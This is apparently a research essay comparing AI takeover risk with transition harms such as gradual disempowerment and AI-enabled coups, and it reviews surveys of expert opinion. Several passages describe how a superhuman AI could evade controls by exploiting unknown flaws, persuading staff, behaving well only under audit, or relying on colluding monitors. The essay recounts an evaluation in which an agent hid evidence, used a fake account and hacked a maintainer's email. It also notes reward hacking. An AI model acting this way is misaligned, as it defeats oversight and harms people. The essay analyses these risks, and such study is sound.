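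In *Asterisk*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with their critics that nobody has solved alignment, that evaluations often miss misalignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both sides want controls that would still work if alignment failed. But Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

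A bank that uses an AI to manage its payments could apply the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but a much stronger system might get around them. It might escape limits on its permissions by exploiting a software flaw that no person knows about, or by persuading an employee to grant it more access. If it could recognize an auditor's test, it could behave well until the test was over. People would be too slow to check everything a superhuman system does, so the bank would need other AI systems to monitor it. If those monitors were also misaligned, they might cooperate with the system they were supposed to watch.

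The AI Futures Project explains the difference with a comparison from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password and some caution with email will stop most criminals, but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which of their programs are on their side, and that attackers will spend limited effort on any one target and cannot escape or change the legal order. A hostile superintelligence would violate these assumptions. Intelligence agencies have good computer security, but they still need to know whether their own employees are loyal, and alignment is the AI equivalent of that loyalty.

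This comparison takes for granted some of the power that an AI system would first have to gain. Mossad begins an operation with a state's money, staff and equipment, while a new AI system begins with whatever access its developer gives it. Narayanan and Kapoor's controls are most useful while a system is still trying to gain that power. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable at this early stage, mainly because they give people time to find a better solution.

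The order of the work matters because a superhuman system with the wrong goals might prevent people from changing them. Alignment would then have to work before anyone built such a system, even though the first one might be years away.

### Paul Christiano's warning

On November 9, 2026, the researcher Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stresses that he speaks in a personal capacity. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) recounts that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people have no more power to stop them than a private citizen has to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance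 of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

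He expects such systems to be misaligned mainly because of how developers train them. Training rewards an AI for getting a high score, and the score only partly reflects what people want. As systems become more capable, they get better at raising the score in ways nobody intended. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done, used a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable and hacked the maintainer's email.

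The agent deceived people and broke into an account while pursuing an assigned task. This is good evidence that a capable system will sometimes treat people as obstacles, but weaker evidence that one would try to take permanent control of the world, which would require far more planning and a much larger goal.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano's immediate recommendation was for developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to twelve months. Otherwise a rival could steal the methods and overtake a developer that later slowed down for safety. He admitted that few people share this view. If he is right, the most urgent step depends more on what AI companies decide than on grants, though a foundation could fund security research or work on an agreement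 to pause.

Christiano is also less strict than *AI 2027* about solving alignment in advance. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will help find a solution as they improve. This could work if the systems doing the research are still trustworthy, but systems that are already misaligned would have reason to hide the fault they were asked to correct.

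### Whether AI would seek power

The best-known argument that misaligned AI would try to take over does not depend on any particular training method. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
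3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. Their efforts will grow until they have disempowered all of humanity.
6. That outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

The usual argument for the third and fourth claims is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all pursue power because it would help them achieve those goals. An agent whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess could both benefit from more computers, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off.

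The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. Money would be useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. The takeover argument depends on the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. He calls this claim *catastrophic goal pursuit*.

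Defenders often support this claim with examples of training that went wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

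The GitHub incident makes this reply less convincing. Claude could almost certainly have explained in conversation why a programmer should not lie to a maintainer or hack an email account. A model can correctly identify an action as wrong and still take it when its training has made completing the task more important. The takeover argument depends on a model's motivation, which Thorstad's test of moral understanding does not measure.

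Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent that starts there can expect to do across many possible goals:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the total reward the agent gets if it acts optimally from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for an agent that gives more weight to later rewards. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still get, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

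"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards. For example, a patient agent might be able to either shut down or move to any of three other states and stay there. If four different rewards are assigned to these four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the highest reward in one case out of four. In the other three, the agent does better by staying on.

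Thorstad changes the example by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed region containing many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the highest reward falls there in nine cases out of twelve. If agents follow this pattern, developers can make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. But if agents would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states does not predict what they will do, and the original argument fails too.

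Thorstad objects more generally that rearranging an agent's rewards on paper reveals little about the values it will acquire in training. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. The theorem therefore needs a further premise about how training produces goals.

Christiano argues that if training teaches AI to seek high scores, a sufficiently capable system may have a reason to take control of the computers and people that assign those scores. This claim is narrower than instrumental convergence, and researchers can test parts of it. They would still have to show that seeking high scores becomes a lasting goal and outweighs everything else the system has learned.

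Thorstad argues that if the case for AI takeover is weaker than many people think, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive, and so may work on AI's immediate harms. How much this changes a reader's priorities depends on how far their estimate of the risk falls. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of human extinction from 10% to 1% should still expect 80 million deaths. At one in a million, they should expect 8,000, and the workers would probably have the stronger claim on the money. Thorstad shows gaps in the leading arguments for takeover, but he does not show that the probability is anywhere near one in a million.

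### Future generations

The future-generations argument begins with the number of people who could live if humanity survives. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's estimates are vastly larger if people settle other planets or if computers can run human minds.

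In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do the most for the far future. They use three estimates of the number of future lives: 10²⁴ as their main figure, 10¹⁸ as a low one and 10¹⁴ for readers who doubt that humanity will last very long or spread beyond Earth. They suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would lower that chance to 0.099%. On average, each $100 would then save a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the most restrictive one. By comparison, a very good malaria charity spends several thousand dollars to save one life.

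The present-lives argument gives a very different figure on the same assumptions. Spending the $1 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which saves an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, or one life for every $12,500. This is still a good result, but no longer better than every alternative. When the risk is this low, almost all of the advantage comes from counting people who do not yet exist.

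Many people doubt that those lives should count in this way. Some philosophers hold that creating another happy person does not make the world better. On that view, extinction is terrible because of the harm to the people it kills, and the lives that never begin add nothing to the loss.

Thorstad raises a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), one that applies even if future people count fully. Bostrom reaches his total by assuming that humanity will last for a very long time if it survives the present danger. But many people who worry about existential risk think the danger is high, and if it stays high, humanity will probably not survive for long.

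Let *v* be the value of one century in which humanity survives, and let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the whole future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 4*v*, or the value of four centuries. A project that reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones, so the project is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*. Because *r* cancels out, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century's value whether the risk is 2% or 20%. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only *v*.

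Longtermists usually reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and cutting the present risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 20*v*, which is 200 times as much as before. AI gives this reply some support, because loss of control may be a danger mainly while people are first building superhuman systems, and aligned systems could then help prevent pandemics and wars.

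The reply works only if the risk falls sharply. If the risk drops from 20% to only 2% a century, the same project is worth one *v*. Aligned AI would also have to protect people from dangerous technologies that AI may help invent. The time of perils is possible, but longtermists need evidence for it because most of the value in their calculation depends on it.

The present-lives argument does not depend on what happens in later centuries. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% saves, in expectation, 160 million people alive today, even if their descendants face the same danger again.

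### What each argument needs

| Premise | Present lives | Future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of strong AGI | While many people now alive are still living | At any time, if work done now still helps |
| Effect of losing control | Kills a large share of living people | Permanently ends or ruins humanity's prospects |
| Effect of work done now | Lowers the risk by enough to compete with other uses of the money | Lowers the risk, even if only very slightly |
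| People not yet born | Need not count | Must count for a great deal |
| Risk in later centuries | Does not matter | Must become very low |

The future-generations and present-lives arguments both require a real chance that AI escapes control, so Thorstad's paper on power-seeking bears on both. His objection about ongoing risk affects only the future-generations argument. A longtermist would give great weight to a takeover that killed few people but permanently ended human self-government. The present-lives argument counts deaths, so it would leave out most of that loss, although people alive now would also lose their freedom.

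Suppose one member of a foundation's board counts only people now alive and another is a longtermist. If both expect strong AGI within ten years, think it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and believe research can noticeably reduce that chance, both should vote to fund the research. The expected loss is 400 million living people, which is reason enough for the first member without any view about the far future. If both instead expect strong AGI in 2150, the first member has almost no reason to fund the research, and the second has a reason only if work done now will still be useful by then.

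## The case that the transition itself could end in irreversible loss

Some researchers think transition problems could become existential risks, because a society could lose its means of recovery during the transition. If they are right, funders comparing these problems with existential risks cannot assume that unemployment or concentrated power will be temporary.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state until they cannot get it back. The scenario does not require a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI that plots against people, and it could occur even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

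### From lost jobs to lost political leverage

Institutions serve people partly because people pressure them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labor. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has lived in a society without it.

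Imagine a democracy that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. An insurance company replaces its claims staff with cheaper AI, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Young people stop training for claims work and firms stop teaching it, so the skills begin to disappear before AI can do the whole job. The same thing happens in other industries. Eventually taxes on wages supply only a tenth of revenue, and taxes on AI companies supply most of the rest.

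A general strike that would once have cut off half the government's income would now cut off a tenth. The government has less reason to pay for good schools, since it no longer depends on what their graduates earn, and more reason to please the few companies that fund it. People can still protest, but the government may no longer have to worry that its police and soldiers will refuse to attack a crowd, because automated forces might never refuse. Elections may continue, but a government now risks much less by ignoring the voters.

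Each step in this chain makes the next more likely but not certain. The best evidence for the link between revenue and accountability comes from *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need little from ordinary taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within about two generations.

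Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their experience is only limited evidence of what would happen if a state needed almost nothing from its citizens.

The chain also depends on how capable AI becomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, but they assume it ends with AI doing nearly everything better than people, including the tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep much of the work of directing and supervising AI, workers will keep some of their leverage.

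*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same process continuing until displaced workers cannot afford to live, and much of its remedy is to meet people's basic needs. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would prevent that poverty, but it would not restore the lost leverage. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue and also warn that citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

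"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The absolute form could end in extinction. The relative form would also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity could no longer choose its own future.

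Governments, markets and public opinion normally restrain one another, but damage to one can also spread to the others. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same to defeat limits on automation, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* route, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by misaligned AI. In the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this second route to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

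Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Fabricated media have made people distrust official information, governments watch their citizens constantly, and badly secured household devices give attackers a way into larger networks. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organize a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

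In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the earlier harms turn a blackout into a global disaster. A society with savings, trusted institutions and secure networks might get through the same blackout in a few weeks. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. It is still a reason to assess together some harms that a funder would normally assess one by one, because the damage from lost trust depends on whether the power grid is also fragile.

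Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible breakdown, but disempowerment could happen while the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track measures that few people collect, such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, together with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

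### How a small group could seize power

People could also lose their leverage quickly if someone deliberately took it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses this danger and cites a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries, and technicians to keep communications working. Any of them can refuse, warn others or change sides, and many coups fail for that reason. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would need far fewer people to cooperate in order to seize power.

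MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways the transition could end in irreversible loss. A president could turn an automated army against the legislature. An employee of the company that built the army's software could hide instructions in it, or a foreign government could hack it. If industry were growing extremely fast, a leading AI company might build its own military force.

They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because less capable AI would be enough to bring it about. A president or chief executive already has some of the power that a misaligned system would first have to gain.

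A human coup using AI could make an AI takeover easier, because removing the people who might resist the coup also removes those who might notice that the AI was misbehaving. The possibility that the AI has goals of its own might make someone planning a coup hesitate, but that offers everyone else limited reassurance.

Alignment research alone would not stop someone from using AI to seize power, because an AI perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator would help with the attempt. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers build models that refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. They also want data centers and chip production spread across several democratic countries. A foundation that funded only work on making AI obey its operators would leave this risk in place and could increase it.

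### Which problems cannot wait

AI takeover and the concentration of power are two of the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse call *grand challenges*. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. People and institutions would not speed up to match, so they would have less time to make decisions. Leaders in 1962 would have had 31 hours, rather than 13 days, to resolve the Cuban missile crisis if events had moved ten times faster.

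Their list includes new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones, regimes that lock in their values, AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, and claims to resources in space. It also includes competition that rewards recklessness, damage to public reasoning, and whether people share the new wealth. They place gradual disempowerment under competition because firms and governments may hand over control to AI for fear of falling behind.

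Someone who puts alignment first can reply that the other problems on the list should wait, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make them irrelevant, while an aligned one can help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, and if AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra money for today's manual searches will make little lasting difference.

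Other problems will arrive before that help does. A group could use AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent to take over a country, and the superintelligence that came later would then belong to that group. Some solutions also take years, however good the advice, because governments have to negotiate treaties and voters have to wait for the next election. Early rules can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force for almost sixty years with little change.

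Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could gain by agreeing now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make an agreement the winner cannot break.

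Their timetable depends on fast progress. They think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates research, is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. If progress is much slower, governments will have more time to negotiate and correct early mistakes, and the case for urgency will be weaker.

### Putting recovery into the calculation

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's meaningful influence over their future. In slightly simplified notation, the total risk is

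*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *g*

Here *p* is the probability that AI contributes to a civilization-scale catastrophe. *Q* is the probability that humanity, after such a catastrophe, avoids all three existential outcomes. The last term, *g*, is the probability of reaching one of those outcomes without such a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's blackout scenario belongs in the first part of the formula, and a quiet loss of political influence belongs in *g*.

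Suppose *p* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and *g* is 1%. The existential risk from catastrophes is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, and adding *g* brings the total to 1.5%. In this invented case, two-thirds of the risk comes from futures without a catastrophe.

A program that prevented a tenth of the catastrophes would lower *p* to 9% and the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. Better food stocks and backup communications that raised *Q* from 95% to 96% would lower the total by 0.1 points, as would reforms that cut *g* by a tenth. With these numbers, preventing catastrophes reduces existential risk the least, although it would also prevent a great deal of suffering that the formula does not include.

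*Q* can be misleading on its own. Suppose a safety program cuts *p* from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing the milder catastrophes. Those that remain are worse on average, so *Q* falls from 95% to 90%. The existential risk from catastrophes is now 4% × 10%, or 0.4%, down from 0.5%, even though the chance of recovering from a catastrophe has fallen.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these probabilities. The formula is true by definition, so it cannot show that the risk is large. It is useful because it makes people specify which part of the risk they think a policy would change.

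### Whether the losses would be permanent

People have rebuilt after past civilizations collapsed, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more closely connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

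Under Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter standard, showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. A society that has not recovered after fifty years, or even several centuries, may still do so later. Kasirzadeh's scenario describes a terrible catastrophe but does not meet this standard.

The case for permanence is stronger where AI keeps a regime in power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the cruelest governments of the past relied on human labor and obedience, which limited how badly they could treat people before they collapsed. AI could remove that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that human supporters change their minds, but a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with new copies.

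Such a regime could still fail. Its leaders might quarrel over control of the AI, a rival state might defeat it, or the loyal copies might cope badly with a world that had changed since their training. Nobody has seen a state of this kind, so it is hard to justify being confident either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid some of the problem by asking how much of the future's expected value a development puts at stake, instead of whether recovery is strictly possible. By this measure, a dictatorship with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever falling is almost as bad as one that can never fall.

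Delegating decisions to an AI becomes a permanent loss of control only when people can no longer reject its advice, change its instructions or replace it, and have no realistic way to regain those options. A city council could follow an AI's budget advice every year and still have all of them.

### Whether democracies would correct course

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios are far too passive. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it. When large numbers of people lose their jobs or their say in government, they organize, and political conflict can change the course of a technology.

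People also respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon make workers unnecessary could lead to strikes, new political parties or bans long before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*. It could stop the slide toward disempowerment, but it could also be violent and destabilizing.

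Jedlička somewhat overstates what the scenarios omit. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. She also allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss voting, boycotts, strikes and revolution, and explain why each might become less effective. But Jedlička is right that neither account examines how a large opposition movement would form or what it might win.

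The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while employers still need workers, and an uprising has a better chance while soldiers can still refuse orders. Voters will probably react while they have considerable power if mass unemployment comes before automated policing, but they may react too late if automated policing comes first.

The early signs could also be reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers in that world would have little reason to protest when protest would be most effective. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that people are keeping their influence.

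Competition between countries makes correction harder. A democracy that limits automation to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect most such limits to be stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. But they believe people can still intervene, which fits Jedlička's view that the outcome is open.

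### Whether everything becomes existential

If job loss can lead to disempowerment, and disempowerment is existential, advocates of almost any social program could claim that it reduces existential risk. The term would then be useless for setting priorities. A similar objection applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of grand challenges. They count a development as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate, painless extinction and an ideal civilization. A technology that let a dictatorship permanently hold 1% of all resources could qualify.

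MacAskill and Moorhouse present this concept as deliberately broader than existential risk. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can also use it by applying the same test to that period. But the threshold only determines which problems go on the list. To choose between them, a funder still has to consider their size, their deadlines and what more money would achieve.

The same test shows that a link to an existential outcome does not by itself make a program a priority. With $100 million, the foundation could retrain 10,000 workers. But a country's workers lose their political leverage only when employers no longer need most of them, so retraining 10,000 would hardly affect that leverage. Nearly all of the program's value would come from helping the workers it retrains.

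Suppose the foundation instead spent the money campaigning for laws that require human officers to approve the use of force by automated police. This would address a specific step in the chain. If *g* is 1% and the campaign reduced it by one ten-thousandth of its value, the risk would fall by one in a million. Across 8 billion people, 8,000 fewer would, on average, permanently lose their say in how they live.

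The two results are close enough that, if only people now alive count, the choice depends on how bad it is to lose political influence forever compared with losing a career.

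## What surveys of experts show

The calculations so far have used invented chances of catastrophe, such as 1% or 5%. Several research groups have asked experts for their own estimates, and some have also asked what worries them and what society should work on. An expert's probability estimate may not match their level of concern or their priorities. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely may still want more research on preventing it, because so much would be lost, while someone who thinks it fairly likely may see nothing useful to do about it yet.

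### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed almost everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 to take part in a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question asking for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

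| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer to this narrower question was higher. Different people answered the other versions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the change in wording seems to have raised the median by about five percentage points. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

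These figures cannot be used directly in the present-lives calculation because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, which most people might survive. An answer of 5% therefore does not mean 400 million expected deaths.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern according to 86% of them, authoritarian control of populations according to 73%, and worsening inequality according to 71%. Researchers evidently take transition problems very seriously. A high rating could mean that they consider a scenario likely, disastrous, or both. They could also give all eleven scenarios the top rating, so the ratings do not show which problem they would fund first.

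Of 1,329 respondents, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does now. The question defined this research to include policy work on spreading AI's benefits, and some respondents saw a version that also mentioned bias. The 70% could therefore include researchers who cared only about unfair hiring software.

Respondents also read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem and answered a question closer to the choice a funder faces. 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. In terms of the marginal comparison, many gave alignment a large *H* but doubted that the next unit of effort would do unusual good.

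AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace described those results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, so the published answers are now three years old.

### One worry per researcher

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. The team first published its findings in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes 4,260 of the survey responses.

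Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote a response named existential risk, but no single worry dominated. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers into about fifty categories, which separated closely related worries. Alignment and control had 4.0%, superintelligent or sentient AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, compared with 14.8% for jobs, concentrated power and inequality. Both totals are upper limits, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories, but they are much closer than the 3.4% alone suggests.

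The question measured which worry was foremost in respondents' minds. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily write "misinformation", because it is already happening. If existential risk had been everyone else's second choice, it would still have scored 3.4%. The result is therefore consistent with the AI Impacts median. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks", but they did not ask respondents to choose between the two.

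About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Even in this group, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### Who answers, and how wording affects them

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who worry about extinction may have been more eager to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who want to be heard. She also objected that the organizers had left out the leading venues for AI ethics.

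Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so that figure probably did not come from people who were already strongly worried about AI. This answers the charge of bias well, but it also means many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

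Such estimates can change enormously depending on how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than those who did not. If a 5% chance of everyone dying fell by that much, expected deaths would fall from 400 million to several hundred. AI researchers may give steadier answers because they are more used to numbers, but it would still be a mistake to treat their 5% as a measurement.

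Respondents' forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every *occupation* only by 2116. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from how people understood the questions.

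The London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also had a low response rate. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analyzed responses from only 4.3% of those they invited. People who choose a career in AI may also view it more favorably than others do. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% in a separate survey of the British public.

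### Whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined whether skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements, so the survey measured attitudes rather than probability estimates.

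Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention.

Field found two clusters of belief among respondents. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that anyone can switch off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. People in the "tool" cluster knew fewer AI safety terms. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors,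 15% thought people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

Field concluded that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks were overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage on AI safety, their views barely changed.

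### "Roots of Disagreement"

A short passage may be too little. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, gave opposing groups eight weeks together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The institute published its report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in 2024 and summarized it in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

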